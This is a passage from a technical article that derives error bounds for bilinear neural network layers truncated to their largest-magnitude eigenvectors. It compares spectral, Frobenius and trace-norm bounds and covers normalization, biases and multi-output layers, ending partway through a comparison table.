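# Error bounds for bilinear neural network layers reduced to their largest eigenvectors

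## What is a bilinear layer, and what does truncating it remove?

A bilinear layer is a neural network layer that computes two linear maps of the same input vector, multiplies the results element by element, and applies a third linear map to the product. Because the layer only multiplies and adds, each of its outputs is a quadratic polynomial in the input, and one symmetric matrix describes that polynomial completely. Most neural network layers are harder to analyze exactly with algebra because they contain a step such as setting every negative number to zero. Bilinear layers therefore interest researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to work out what a network computes from its internals.

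For a layer with several hundred inputs, the matrix has too many entries to read. Its largest eigenvalues and their eigenvectors give a much shorter description. Leaving out the rest introduces an error, and the omitted eigenvalues limit its size. The central question is whether this description can be trusted on every possible input, including untested ones.

### From gated units to a quadratic form

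The standard feed-forward layer, or multilayer perceptron (MLP), multiplies its input by a matrix, applies a fixed nonlinear function to each entry of the result, and multiplies by a second matrix. Dauphin, Fan and colleagues (2016), in *Language Modeling with Gated Convolutional Networks*, introduced an alternative, the gated linear unit (GLU). It has two input matrices, W and V. The entries of Vx pass through a nonlinear function σ, originally the sigmoid, whose values lie between 0 and 1. Each resulting number then multiplies the matching entry of Wx and so acts as a gate, letting more or less of that entry through. Transformers, the networks behind current language models, add an output matrix P:

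GLU(x) = P( Wx ⊙ σ(Vx) )

Here ⊙ stands for multiplication element by element. Deleting σ leaves the bilinear layer:

f(x) = P( Wx ⊙ Vx )

The layer is called bilinear because the product it computes is linear in each of its two factors. The layer itself is not linear, since doubling the input quadruples the output.

To explain what such a layer does, one first picks something to explain. An output direction u is a vector in the layer's output space, and the quantity of interest is u · f(x). In an image classifier u might be the direction that yields the score for the digit 5 (a class score before conversion to a probability is a logit). In a language model it might be a feature found by a sparse autoencoder, a model trained on a network's activations to rewrite them as a few active features from a large dictionary. Setting c = Pᵀu gives every hidden unit h a coefficient c_h, and the output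 along u becomes

u · f(x) = Σ_h c_h (Wx)_h (Vx)_h = Σ_j Σ_k M_jk x_j x_k = xᵀMx, with M_jk = Σ_h c_h W_hj V_hk.

The matrix M holds some redundant information. The entries M_jk and M_kj both multiply the same product x_j x_k, so only their sum affects the output. With two inputs, a matrix with 1 in the top right corner and zeros elsewhere computes x₁x₂. So does a matrix with 5 in the top right, −4 in the bottom left and zeros on the diagonal. In general M is the sum of a symmetric part, (M + Mᵀ)/2, and an antisymmetric part A = (M − Mᵀ)/2, for which Aᵀ = −A. A number equals its own transpose, so xᵀAx = xᵀAᵀx = −xᵀAx, and the only number equal to its own negative is zero. The antisymmetric part therefore contributes nothing on any input. What remains is the interaction matrix,

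Q = (M + Mᵀ)/2, with u · f(x) = xᵀQx.

Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*, use the term because each entry measures how strongly a pair of inputs acts together on the chosen output. Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues (2025), in *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models*, symmetrise their layers only after training, which does not change the function the layers compute.

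Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Are Two Networks the Same?* that two bilinear layers compute the same function exactly when their symmetric parts agree, even if their weights differ. For a single output, this is easy to verify because the outputs determine Q. The input with 1 in position j and zeros elsewhere gives Q_jj. The input with 1 in positions j and k and zeros elsewhere gives Q_jj + Q_kk + 2Q_jk, from which we can find Q_jk. The eigenvalues of Q therefore depend only on the function. They stay the same if we reorder the hidden units, exchange W and V, or multiply a row of W by ten and divide the matching row of V by ten.

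Many layers add a bias, a constant vector, to each linear map, which gives (Wx + b) ⊙ (Vx + d). This product has constant, linear and quadratic terms. A standard fix is to put a 1 in front of the input, giving the lifted input x̃ = (1, x), and to attach b and d to W and V as extra first columns. The layer is then a product of two plain linear maps of x̃, and everything above applies with a matrix that has one more row and column. Its top-left entry holds the constant term, the rest of its first row and column holds half of each linear coefficient, and the remaining block is the Q of the layer without biases. An input of length one lifts to a vector of length √2, so any bound for inputs of length one needs adjusting when the layer has biases.

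Pearce and colleagues left biases out of most of their models and saw no loss of performance, except on a toy task that required comparing a similarity score with a threshold. Without a bias, the model learned quadratic regularities in the data as a substitute for the threshold, and these generalised poorly. The constant input matters more when layers are stacked. Dooms and colleagues explain that without it, L bilinear layers can produce only terms of degree exactly 2^L, while with the lifted input they can produce terms of every degree up to 2^L.

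### Eigenvectors and the tail

A matrix usually changes both the length and the direction of a vector. An eigenvector of Q is a nonzero vector that Q only stretches, shrinks or reverses, so that Qv = λv for some number λ, its eigenvalue. Symmetric matrices are especially well behaved in this respect. By the spectral theorem, a symmetric matrix with n rows has n eigenvectors v₁, …, vₙ of length one, all at right angles to each other, and all its eigenvalues are real numbers. Q is then the sum of the matrices λᵢvᵢvᵢᵀ, and the output becomes

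xᵀQx = Σᵢ λᵢ (vᵢ · x)².

Each eigenvector is a pattern in input space. The number vᵢ · x measures how much of that pattern the input contains, and the output is a weighted sum of the squares of these numbers. Different input coordinates can interact with each other, but different eigenvector patterns don't, so it makes sense to inspect the patterns one at a time. For example, in the digit classifiers of Pearce and colleagues, the two strongest positive eigenvectors for the digit 5 detect its horizontal top stroke at different positions, while the negative ones mostly correspond to shapes that count against a 5.

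Because the overlap between the input and the pattern is squared, v and −v describe the same term, and an input that matches the pattern produces the same value as one that matches its negative. An input that overlaps equally with the pattern's positive and negative regions produces a value near zero, because the overlaps cancel before the squaring. Only the sign of λᵢ determines whether the term raises or lowers the output.

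Truncation means ordering the eigenvalues by absolute value, keeping the first k with their eigenvectors, and setting the rest to zero. The ordering ignores signs because a large negative eigenvalue affects the output as much as a large positive one. The exact output splits into two sums:

xᵀQx = Σ_{i ≤ k} λᵢ (vᵢ · x)² + Σ_{i > k} λᵢ (vᵢ · x)²

The left-hand sum is the truncated layer, and the right-hand sum is the contribution of the tail, meaning the discarded eigenvalues and the matrix T they form with their eigenvectors. For a layer with 512 inputs, Q has 131,328 distinct entries, while ten eigenvectors and their eigenvalues take 5,130 numbers. Whether ten are enough depends on how quickly the eigenvalues of trained layers decrease, which has to be measured.

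Truncation removes another quadratic form, xᵀTx, which anyone with the weights can write down exactly. The resulting error depends on the input's direction. It is zero for an input built entirely from the kept eigenvectors and equals the whole output for an input along a discarded one. For inputs of a given length, the largest possible error is proportional to τ = |λ_{k+1}|, the magnitude of the largest discarded eigenvalue.

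Truncation removes the effect of certain input patterns on one chosen output without deleting any hidden units. Each output direction has its own interaction matrix, with its own eigenvectors and tail.

### One hidden unit by hand

The simplest case is a single hidden unit with output (w · x)(v · x), where w and v are the unit's rows of W and V (v without an index is a row of weights here, not an eigenvector). Its interaction matrix is Q = (wvᵀ + vwᵀ)/2. Q maps any vector orthogonal to both w and v to zero, so at most two of its eigenvalues are nonzero, and their eigenvectors lie in the span of w and v.

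One can find them by symmetry. Let ŵ and v̂ be w and v rescaled to length one, and let |w| and |v| be the original lengths. Applying Q to the sum ŵ + v̂ gives back the same vector times (w · v + |w||v|)/2. Applying it to the difference ŵ − v̂ gives back the difference times (w · v − |w||v|)/2. The two eigenvalues are therefore

λ₊ = (w · v + |w||v|)/2 and λ₋ = (w · v − |w||v|)/2.

Since |w · v| ≤ |w||v|, we have λ₊ ≥ 0 and λ₋ ≤ 0. Each hidden unit therefore contributes one positive and one negative eigenvalue unless w and v are parallel. In that case, the unit computes a multiple of a square and one of the eigenvalues is zero.

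Take w = (1, 0) and v = (0, 1), so that the unit computes x₁x₂. Here w · v = 0 and both lengths are 1, which gives eigenvalues +1/2 and −1/2. The eigenvectors are (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2, and the decomposition is the school identity x₁x₂ = (x₁ + x₂)²/4 − (x₁ − x₂)²/4. For inputs restricted to 0 and 1, the product is a logical AND:

| x₁ | x₂ | Positive term, (x₁ + x₂)²/4 | Negative term, −(x₁ − x₂)²/4 | Output x₁x₂ |
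|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1/4 | −1/4 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1/4 | −1/4 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The two terms cancel when only one input is on, and only the positive term remains when both are on, so the unit needs both terms to compute AND. Keeping only the positive eigenvalue would make the unit output 1/4 whenever a single input is on, and 0 instead of −1 at the input (1, −1). The two eigenvalues have the same absolute value, so ranking by absolute value doesn't favor either one, and a sensible truncation keeps both or neither.

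The error from truncating a single unit depends on the angle between w and v, and is largest when the unit multiplies two unrelated quantities. With w = (1, 0) and v = (0.8, 0.6), the eigenvalues are 0.9 and −0.1, and dropping the smaller one causes little error because the unit nearly squares a single quantity.

For a full layer, Q is the sum of many such matrices, one per hidden unit, each multiplied by its coefficient c_h. With m hidden units, Q has at most 2m nonzero eigenvalues, and never more than the number of inputs. The eigenvectors of the sum generally differ from those of the separate units, so the pairs need not survive, though they sometimes do. In a six-layer language model, Pearce and colleagues examined a feature that detects negated sentiment and becomes active only if a negation such as "not" occurs together with a sentiment word. Two eigenvalues, +0.62 and −0.66, stood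 out from the rest, much as in the table. Pearce and colleagues say they chose this example by hand, so it shows that trained networks can contain the pattern but not how common it is.

### Where the proposal came from

For some years, researchers studied the bilinear layer mainly as part of the search for better gates. Dauphin and colleagues found that it outperformed purely linear layers, but the gated unit lowered perplexity, a measure of a model's uncertainty about the next word, by another 20 points. In *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, Shazeer (2020) traces the bilinear layer to a 2007 paper by Andriy Mnih and Geoffrey Hinton and compares several gates in one transformer, with parameters and computation held equal. The bilinear version reached a log-perplexity of 1.648 on held-out text, better than the 1.677 of the usual ReLU layer, which sets negative entries to zero. It was slightly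 worse than SwiGLU, a gated unit with a smoother function that many current language models use, which reached 1.636.

In *A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability*, Sharkey (2023) gave a different reason to care about these layers, which is that people can analyse them. Sharkey wrote the layer as a third-order tensor, an array of numbers with three indices, one for the output and two for the pair of inputs. Each output feature is then a sum of pairwise interactions between input features, and one can study each pair separately. In a ReLU layer, the effect of one input feature depends on all the others at once, and no such sum exists. Sharkey's suggestions for analysing the tensor include looking at its largest entries and applying a higher-order version of the singular value decomposition, but the note contains no experiments.

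The eigenvector method appeared a year later in a workshop paper by Pearce, Dooms and Rigg (2024), *Weight-based Decomposition*. They first fixed an output direction, which reduces the three-index tensor to a single matrix, so the spectral theorem applies. The direction can be one that already has a meaning, such as the logit of a digit. They tried the method on small image classifiers and a one-layer language model. A longer paper by Pearce and colleagues, presented at ICLR in 2025, extended it to deeper language models and features from sparse autoencoders. In its discussion, they remarked that one could "plausibly prove bounds on a layer's outputs" by measuring the weights that an explanation leaves out, but they did not compute any such bound.

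Tarasov, Ahmadi-Asl and colleagues (2026), in *Tensor Methods for Language Models*, count only a handful of recent works that analyze this kind of multilinear structure, and they know of no earlier interpretability survey that covers them.

### Do bilinear layers work in practice?

When training data is plentiful, networks with bilinear layers so far seem to perform only slightly worse than standard ones. Pearce and colleagues trained six-layer transformers of about 30 million parameters on simple children's stories. After equal numbers of passes over the data, the bilinear model had a loss of 1.337 against 1.321 for SwiGLU, which needed 6% fewer passes to match the bilinear model's final loss. After equal training time, the gap was 0.001. They also converted TinyLlama-1.1B, an existing model with 1.1 billion parameters. Its gate contains the function z · sigmoid(βz), which becomes linear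 at β = 0, so they lowered β to zero over 120 million tokens of text and trained for 280 million more. The loss ended about 0.05 above that of a copy that received the same extra training with its gate intact, and the gap was still narrowing. Riggs (2026), in *Tensor-Transformer Variants are Surprisingly Performant*, trained four models of about 500 million parameters and found bilinear and SwiGLU layers practically equal. Models that also used a bilinear version of attention needed about 4% more data to reach the same loss. Riggs gives a wider range for that attention variant, from 15% worse to 10% better, partly because earlier runs at the size of GPT-2 small did much worse, perhaps because their settings were tuned for standard attention. Bilinear layers compare less well on small datasets. On photographs of house numbers, Dooms and colleagues measured accuracies 1.5 to 2.2 percentage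 points below those of ReLU networks of the same depth, and they warn that ReLU networks keep improving with repeated passes over the data where bilinear ones sometimes do not. The largest model in any of these comparisons, TinyLlama, is far smaller than a frontier model, and it became bilinear only after ordinary training.

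## How wrong can a truncated layer be on an input of length one?

The error of a truncated layer is the contribution of its tail,

e(x) = xᵀTx = Σ_{i > k} λᵢ (vᵢ · x)².

Let pᵢ = (vᵢ · x)² be the squared projection of the input x onto eigenvector vᵢ. By Pythagoras' theorem, p₁ + … + pₙ = |x|², which is 1 for an input of length one. The pᵢ are nonnegative, so those for the discarded eigenvectors sum to at most 1. The kept eigenvectors account for the rest of the sum and contribute no truncation error.

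The error is thus a weighted average of the discarded eigenvalues and zero. Each discarded eigenvalue has weight pᵢ, and zero has whatever weight is left over. An average can't fall outside the range of the numbers that go into it, so

min(0, λ_min) ≤ e(x) ≤ max(0, λ_max),

where λ_min and λ_max are the smallest and largest discarded eigenvalues, signs included. The endpoint farther from zero has absolute value τ, and therefore |e(x)| ≤ τ on every unit-norm input. No smaller number would do. The input x = v_{k+1} puts all the weight on one discarded eigenvalue, and its error is λ_{k+1}, whose size is τ. The general fact behind this is that the largest and smallest values of a quadratic form on unit vectors are the matrix's largest and smallest eigenvalues. Garcia, Mashreghi and colleagues (2026), in *Unitarily invariant norms*, derive it as part of the Courant–Fischer theorem, which describes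 every eigenvalue of a symmetric matrix in a similar way.

If a matrix has eigenvalues 3, −2, 0.4, −0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and we keep the first two, the error on a unit-norm input lies between −0.3 and 0.4. This signed range is sometimes more useful than τ alone. If the truncated output is above 0.3, the exact output must be positive, and if it is below −0.4, the exact output must be negative. Between those values, the truncated layer can get the sign wrong. For an input along the third eigenvector, the exact output is 0.4 and the truncated output is zero, which is a relative error of 100%.

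For a particular input, the kept eigenvectors alone give a tighter bound. The weight on the tail is 1 minus the weight on the kept eigenvectors, so

|e(x)| ≤ τ (1 − p₁ − … − p_k).

If 90% of an input's squared length lies along the kept eigenvectors, the error is at most τ/10. In the example, a truncated output of 2.4 requires p₁ to be at least 0.8, because only the first eigenvalue can raise the output. That leaves at most 0.2 for the tail, so the error is at most 0.08. The largest errors therefore can't occur on the inputs with the strongest responses. How much of a typical input lies along the tail depends on the data, and is covered in a later section.

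### Three valid bounds, one of them exact

People also measure a tail by its Frobenius norm or its discarded mass, and both give valid bounds on the error. For the Frobenius norm, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

|Σ λᵢpᵢ| ≤ √(Σ λᵢ²) · √(Σ pᵢ²),

with all sums over the tail. The last factor is at most 1, because squaring numbers between 0 and 1 doesn't increase them and the pᵢ add up to at most 1. For the discarded mass, it is enough that no single pᵢ exceeds 1, so that the error is at most Σ |λᵢ|.

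These bounds are looser because they allow for inputs longer than one. The discarded mass would be the true worst case only if an input of length one could have a squared projection of 1 on each of the r discarded eigenvectors, but such an input has length √r. The three numbers always satisfy τ ≤ Frobenius norm ≤ discarded mass, and they are equal only when at most one discarded eigenvalue is nonzero. The gaps are widest when all r discarded eigenvalues have the same size. The Frobenius norm is then √r times τ, and the discarded mass is r times τ.

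| Bound on a unit-norm input | Formula over the tail | Tail 0.4, −0.3, 0.2, 0.1 | Tail of 500 eigenvalues of size 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest discarded eigenvalue, τ | max \|λᵢ\| | 0.4 | 0.05 |
| Frobenius norm | √(Σ λᵢ²) | 0.55 | 1.12 |
| Discarded mass | Σ \|λᵢ\| | 1.0 | 25 |

The choice of bound changes the answer by a factor of 2.5 in the short tail and 500 in the long one. If the largest kept eigenvalue were 1, the truncated layer would seem worthless judged by the discarded mass, although its output is never off by more than 0.05.

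All three measures are Schatten norms of the tail, a family that Garcia and colleagues describe. A Schatten norm raises the singular values of a matrix to a power p, adds them up and takes the p-th root. For a symmetric matrix, the singular values are the absolute values of the eigenvalues. For the tail, p = 1 gives the trace norm, which is the discarded mass; p = 2 gives the Frobenius norm; and the limit of large p gives the spectral norm, which is τ.

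People quote the looser Frobenius bound partly because it can be computed without finding the tail's eigenvalues. The squared Frobenius norm of a matrix is the sum of its squared entries, so one can subtract the squares of the kept eigenvalues from the sum of squared entries of Q and take the square root. In the six-eigenvalue example this gives √(13.3 − 13) = 0.55. The Frobenius norm also suits least-squares methods, and *The Singular Value Decomposition, Applications and Beyond* (2015) describes it as the usual starting point for low-rank approximation. Dooms and colleagues use this norm to state the compression error of their multilayer networks, combining the discarded parts of several bonds into one total. They leave a bound on the loss to future work.

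The spectral norm of a very large matrix can be slow to compute. *Efficient computation of the density matrix with error control* (2019) deals with matrices spread across many computers, where the spectral norm is hard to implement efficiently. It replaces the norm with an upper bound that is faster to compute and combines the Frobenius norms of blocks of the matrix. With blocks of 100 or 500 rows, this bound was much smaller than the full Frobenius norm and grew with matrix size in the same way as the spectral norm. In *Randomized Numerical Linear Algebra*, Martinsson and Tropp (2020) describe matrices that arrive as a stream of updates, each of which the program must discard after processing. Guarantees in the weaker norms are often the practical choice for such matrices.

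An ordinary computer finds all the eigenvalues of an interaction matrix of width 512 in well under a second, so there is little reason to report a looser number as the worst-case error. Small inaccuracies in the weights don't matter much. An inequality due to Leon Mirsky, which Garcia and colleagues prove, implies that changing a matrix changes each ordered singular value by at most the spectral norm of the change. If rounding the weights alters Q by a matrix of spectral norm 0.001, then τ changes by at most 0.001.

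Tropp (2015), in *An Introduction to Matrix Concentration Inequalities*, warns that "Frobenius-norm error bounds are typically vacuous". Tropp's example is a matrix that adds white noise to one true pattern of strength 1. A good approximation keeps the pattern and leaves the noise as its error. But noise spreads over every dimension, so in a large matrix its Frobenius norm can be large even when its spectral norm is small. An approximation that keeps only the noise and misses the pattern has a Frobenius error of exactly 1, so it can satisfy the same Frobenius bound as the good one. The same problem arises with any long, flat tail of eigenvalues. The Frobenius bound remains true, but it can't distinguish a large error in one direction from many tiny errors in different directions.

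The discarded mass is the right bound when we know only that each projection vᵢ · x lies between −1 and 1, with no limit on the length of x. If the discarded eigenvalues all have the same sign, an input with every projection equal to 1 has an error equal to the discarded mass. The worst-case error therefore depends on which inputs are allowed, and τ is its exact value for inputs of length one.

### Could a different choice of patterns do better?

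The eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues are one choice of k patterns. Someone might prefer other patterns, perhaps because they are easier to recognize, and hope for a smaller error as well. The Eckart–Young–Mirsky theorem rules out the smaller error. For every matrix X of rank at most k,

‖Q − X‖ ≥ |λ_{k+1}|,

where ‖ · ‖ is the spectral norm, and truncation achieves equality. The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions in its output, and a weighted sum of k squared patterns has a matrix of rank at most k.

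The proof is a dimension count. A matrix X of rank at most k maps a subspace of at least n − k dimensions to zero, and the first k + 1 eigenvectors of Q span a subspace of k + 1 dimensions. These dimensions add up to more than n, so the two subspaces share a vector z of length one. Since Xz = 0, we have (Q − X)z = Qz. Because z is a combination of eigenvectors whose eigenvalues are all at least |λ_{k+1}| in size, Qz has length at least |λ_{k+1}|, and so the error of X on z is at least this large.

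When X is symmetric, the spectral norm of Q − X is the largest error in the output over unit-norm inputs. Truncation therefore has the smallest worst-case error of any description that uses the squares of k patterns, even if those patterns aren't orthogonal and their coefficients can take any value. For instance, k features from a sparse autoencoder might be easier to interpret, but they can't give a smaller worst-case error.

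According to *The Singular Value Decomposition, Applications and Beyond*, Carl Eckart and Gale Young proved the theorem for the Frobenius norm in 1936, and Mirsky extended it in 1960 to every norm that rotations leave unchanged. *CUR Low Rank Approximation at Deterministic Sublinear Cost* (2019) gives the optimal error as the largest discarded singular value in the spectral norm and the square root of the sum of the squared discarded singular values in the Frobenius norm. Mirsky's extension also covers the trace norm, so the same truncation minimizes all three numbers in the table, and the disagreement over bounds does not affect which eigenvalues to keep.

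Truncation is not always the only approximation with the smallest worst-case error. In the six-eigenvalue example, lowering the kept eigenvalue from 3 to 2.7 adds an error of up to 0.3 along the first eigenvector, but the worst case stays at 0.4. This change does increase the error in the Frobenius norm, under which truncation is the unique best approximation unless the last kept eigenvalue and the first discarded one are equal in size.

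The theorem also has a loophole for bilinear layers, because they compute products as well as squares. For the product x₁x₂, with its eigenvalues of +1/2 and −1/2, keeping one eigenvector leaves an error of 1/2. Yet the matrix before symmetrization, with a single 1 in the top right corner, has rank one and is exact. It differs from Q by an antisymmetric matrix of spectral norm 1/2, just as the theorem requires, but that difference never reaches the output. More generally, any positive and negative eigenvalue can share one product. For positive a and b,

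a(v₁ · x)² − b(v₂ · x)² = (√a v₁ · x + √b v₂ · x)(√a v₁ · x − √b v₂ · x).

A description with k products can therefore match one with 2k eigenvectors if half of their eigenvalues are negative. In the six-eigenvalue example, one product captures both 3 and −2. Each product still takes two vectors to write down, so using products reduces the number of terms but not the amount of information.

### Keeping only the positive eigenvalues

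Numerical libraries commonly return the eigenvalues of a symmetric matrix in order of signed value, so it is easy to rank them that way by mistake. Taking the k largest then keeps only positive eigenvalues, if there are at least k of them. In the six-eigenvalue example, this means keeping 3 and 0.4, and the worst error is 2 instead of 0.4. Keeping all four positive eigenvalues leaves the worst error at 2, because the eigenvalue −2 is still missing.

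The negation feature of Pearce and colleagues has two outlying eigenvalues, +0.62 and −0.66, and dropping the negative one would make an explanation of the feature misleading. For an input of length one with half of its squared length along each eigenvector, the two terms sum to (0.62 − 0.66)/2 = −0.02, so the feature barely activates. The positive term alone gives 0.31, half of its maximum. Pearce and colleagues found that a sentiment feature on its own has about this effect, activating both eigenvectors equally so that they cancel. An explanation that kept only the positive eigenvalue would therefore predict a response to "good" as well as to "not good", and would miss that the circuit distinguishes between them.

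Negative eigenvalues can also determine a classification. Pearce and colleagues traced how a digit classifier handled a badly drawn 5. The positive eigenvectors supported 5, 6 and 8 roughly equally, and the classifier correctly chose 5 because the negative eigenvectors suppressed it by far the least. Dooms and colleagues describe a similar case in a deeper network. The strongest positive feature favored 9, but many negative features suppressed 9, so the correct answer, 3, came out slightly ahead.

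Many small discarded eigenvalues, as in the second case, can't add up to a large error within a single layer on a unit-norm input, because they share a total weight of at most 1. A thousand discarded eigenvalues of −0.05 can change an output by at most 0.05, the same limit as for one. They can still change which output is largest if the truncated outputs differ by less than the possible error.

### Replacing the tail with a constant

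Truncation sets every discarded eigenvalue to zero, which is a poor guess if they all lie on one side of it. Let a and b be the smallest and largest discarded eigenvalues, and let P = Σ_{i > k} vᵢvᵢᵀ be the tail's projector, the matrix that keeps the part of an input along the discarded eigenvectors and removes the rest. Instead of dropping T, one can replace it with cP, where c = (a + b)/2 is the midpoint of the range. The error becomes

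Σ_{i > k} (λᵢ − c) pᵢ.

Every discarded eigenvalue is within (b − a)/2 of c, so the error on a unit-norm input is at most (b − a)/2, half the width of their range. The unit eigenvectors for a and b reach this bound, with errors of opposite sign. Any other constant would be farther from either a or b, so the midpoint c gives the smallest worst-case error.

The correction needs only one extra number and no extra eigenvectors. The part of an input along the tail is whatever the kept eigenvectors leave over, so

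xᵀPx = |x|² − p₁ − … − p_k.

The benefit depends on how lopsided the tail is:

- For the tail 0.4, −0.3, 0.2, 0.1, the midpoint is 0.05 and the worst error falls from 0.4 to 0.35.
- For 500 eigenvalues all equal to +0.05, the midpoint is 0.05 and the error vanishes completely.
- For 250 eigenvalues of +0.05 and 250 of −0.05, the midpoint is zero and nothing changes.

The correction never increases the worst-case error, since a and b both lie between −τ and τ. If all discarded eigenvalues have the same sign, the correction at least halves that error. Eigenvalues of exactly zero count as discarded, so the range may reach zero in a layer with few hidden units. This does not conflict with the Eckart–Young–Mirsky theorem, because cP usually has a high rank. cP is still simple to describe because it acts the same way on all the discarded directions.

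The corrected matrix also equals cI + Σ_{i ≤ k} (λᵢ − c) vᵢvᵢᵀ, where I is the identity matrix. On inputs of length one, the term cI contributes the constant c. Adding a multiple of the identity to Q therefore moves every output by the same amount, and a layer whose eigenvalues are all close to 2 is nearly constant on these inputs. *A characterization of Hermitian matrices with variable diagonal and smallest operator norm* (2011) studies a more general shift, in which each diagonal entry can change separately. When this shift makes the spectral norm as small as possible, the largest eigenvalue is the negative of the smallest, because otherwise adding a multiple of the identity would reduce the norm further.

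With the correction, the largest eigenvalues are not always the best ones to keep. Suppose the eigenvalues are 3, 2.9, 2.8 and 0.1, and we can keep only one. Keeping 3 leaves a range from 0.1 to 2.9 and a worst error of 1.4. Keeping 0.1 leaves a range from 2.8 to 3 and a worst error of 0.1. The best choice is to sort the eigenvalues by signed value and keep k from the two ends so that the remaining range is as narrow as possible.

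### Longer inputs and normalization

Few layers receive inputs of length exactly one. An input of length r is r times a unit-norm input, and since the output is quadratic, its error is r² times as large. The general bound is

|e(x)| ≤ τ |x|².

The bound stays exact for inputs of every length. As the input gets longer, the exact output and the possible error grow by the same factor, so the ratio of τ to the largest eigenvalue means the same thing at every length. τ alone means little unless the input length is known.

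In most current transformers a normalization step fixes that length. Zhang, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Sphere Retraction Normalizations*, call RMSNorm the de facto standard. RMS stands for root mean square, and RMSNorm divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries:

RMSNorm(x) = x / √(ε + mean of xⱼ²).

The tiny constant ε prevents division by zero. If we ignore ε, the mean squared entry of the result is 1, so a vector with d entries has squared length d. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (2025) therefore gives the length as √d. Including ε makes the length slightly less than √d.

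For an input of length √d, the error bound is τd, where τ is the largest discarded eigenvalue. At width 512, a τ of 0.05 allows an error of up to 25.6. The factor is d because the input enters a bilinear layer twice. *Spectral Unlearning* (2026) makes the same conversion for linear layers, where the input enters once and the factor is √d. The looser bounds for a bilinear layer also grow by a factor of d. With 500 discarded eigenvalues of 0.05 at this width, the Frobenius bound becomes about 572 and the discarded-mass bound becomes 12,800.

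The unscaled discarded mass of 25 is not a valid error bound for normalized inputs, because an input that lies entirely in the tail has an error of 25.6. The error is 25 when the input's squared length of 512 is spread evenly over all 512 eigenvectors. Each squared projection is then 1, and the 500 discarded terms, each positive 0.05, add up to 25. The midpoint correction removes both errors if the discarded eigenvalues are all equal.

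#### Learned gains

RMSNorm usually multiplies each entry of the normalized vector by its own learned gain γⱼ. Unequal gains stretch the sphere of possible inputs into an ellipsoid. If γ_max is the largest gain in absolute value, the error is at most τ d γ_max². With γ_max = 2, the 25.6 above becomes 102.4. This bound can be far too pessimistic, because the worst discarded eigenvector might lie along entries with small gains.

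The exact method is to absorb the gains into the matrix before truncating. Let Γ be the diagonal matrix of gains and y the normalized vector before the gains. The layer then computes

(Γy)ᵀQ(Γy) = yᵀ(ΓQΓ)y,

and y again lies on a sphere of radius √d. The eigenvalues of ΓQΓ give an exact bound, with d times its own largest discarded eigenvalue as the worst error.

The gains need to be absorbed before truncating, because truncating first can drop the wrong eigenvector. Suppose Q is diagonal with entries 1 and 0.5, and the gains are 0.5 and 2. Truncating Q to one eigenvalue drops the 0.5. But ΓQΓ has entries 0.25 and 2, so the dropped direction is the one with the larger eigenvalue once the gains are included. With d = 2, dropping it causes an error of up to 4. Absorbing the gains first means dropping the 0.25 instead, which causes an error of at most 0.5.

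Zhang and colleagues mention a normalization scheme called ScaleNorm, which divides by the Euclidean length and multiplies by one learned number g. Its outputs have length |g|, so the worst error is τg². In the image classifiers of Dooms and colleagues, normalization divides by a single average, which is fixed after training and which they merge into a neighboring weight matrix. This keeps the network a polynomial but doesn't give every input the same length, so an error guarantee needs a separate limit on the length of the layer's inputs.

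#### Biases

For a layer with biases, the lifted input (1, x) has squared length 1 + |x|². The bound is therefore 2τ on unit-norm inputs and (d + 1)τ after RMS normalization without gains, where τ comes from the larger, lifted matrix. At width 512, the extra 1 makes almost no difference to the second bound. The bound is no longer sharp in general, because the first entry of a lifted input is always 1. On unit-norm inputs, the error can reach 2τ only if a discarded eigenvector with eigenvalue of size τ has a first entry of ±1/√2.

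Keeping the constant and linear terms in full avoids this problem and requires storing one number and one vector for each output direction. Truncating only the quadratic part then gives an error of xᵀTx, and the sharp bound τ|x|² applies without adjustment for the biases.

Some normalization layers also add a learned bias vector β after the gains, which moves the center of the ellipsoid away from zero. The lifted matrix can absorb β too, since (1, Γy + β) is a linear function of (1, y). Another option is to substitute Γy + β into the layer's formula, keep the resulting constant and linear terms, and truncate only ΓQΓ. The worst error is then d times the largest discarded eigenvalue of ΓQΓ, the same as without β.

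## What happens to the bound when a layer has many outputs?

A layer with m outputs has m interaction matrices, Q₁ to Q_m, which usually have different eigenvectors. Truncating each matrix separately leaves m tails, T₁ to T_m, with largest discarded eigenvalues τ₁ to τ_m. The errors on an input x form a vector,

e(x) = (xᵀT₁x, …, xᵀT_mx),

and the worst error of the whole layer is the greatest length of this vector over unit-norm inputs:

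E = max |e(x)| over all x with |x| = 1.

A vector is at least as long as its largest entry, so E is at least the largest τ. Each entry of the error vector is at most that output's τ in size, so E is at most √(τ₁² + … + τ_m²). For a classifier with ten classes and a τ of 0.05 for each, E lies between 0.05 and √10 × 0.05 ≈ 0.16. It reaches 0.16 only if a single input produces the worst error in all ten outputs. E is also the largest error along any output direction u of length one, since the error along u is u · e(x). As with a single output, all of these errors grow with the squared length of the input.

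### Tighter bounds from the overlap between tails

The root of the summed squares is the same whether or not the outputs have their worst errors on the same inputs. Two other bounds depend on how the outputs' errors line up across inputs.

One upper bound on E comes from flattening each tail into a row of n² entries and stacking the rows into an m × n² matrix R. Multiplying R by the vector of all products x_j x_k gives e(x). This vector has norm one when x does, so E is at most the spectral norm of R. For a matrix that isn't symmetric, the spectral norm is the largest singular value, which is the greatest factor by which the matrix lengthens any vector. The Frobenius norm of R is at least as large as its spectral norm, so it is also a valid bound, and it is easier to compute because it is just the square root of the sum of R's squared entries.

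The other stacks the tails on top of each other as n-column blocks. For a unit-norm x, |xᵀT_a x| is at most the length of T_a x, so

|e(x)|² ≤ Σ_a |T_a x|² = xᵀ(Σ_a T_a²)x.

E is then at most the square root of the largest eigenvalue of Σ_a T_a². This stacked bound is never larger than the square root of the sum of the squared τ's, and it takes one eigenvalue computation on an n × n matrix.

The table compares the bounds for ten outputs, each with τ = 0.05.

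| What the ten tails contain | Exact E | Root of summed τ² | Stacked | Flattened | Frobenius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One eigenvector each, all at right angles | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.16 |
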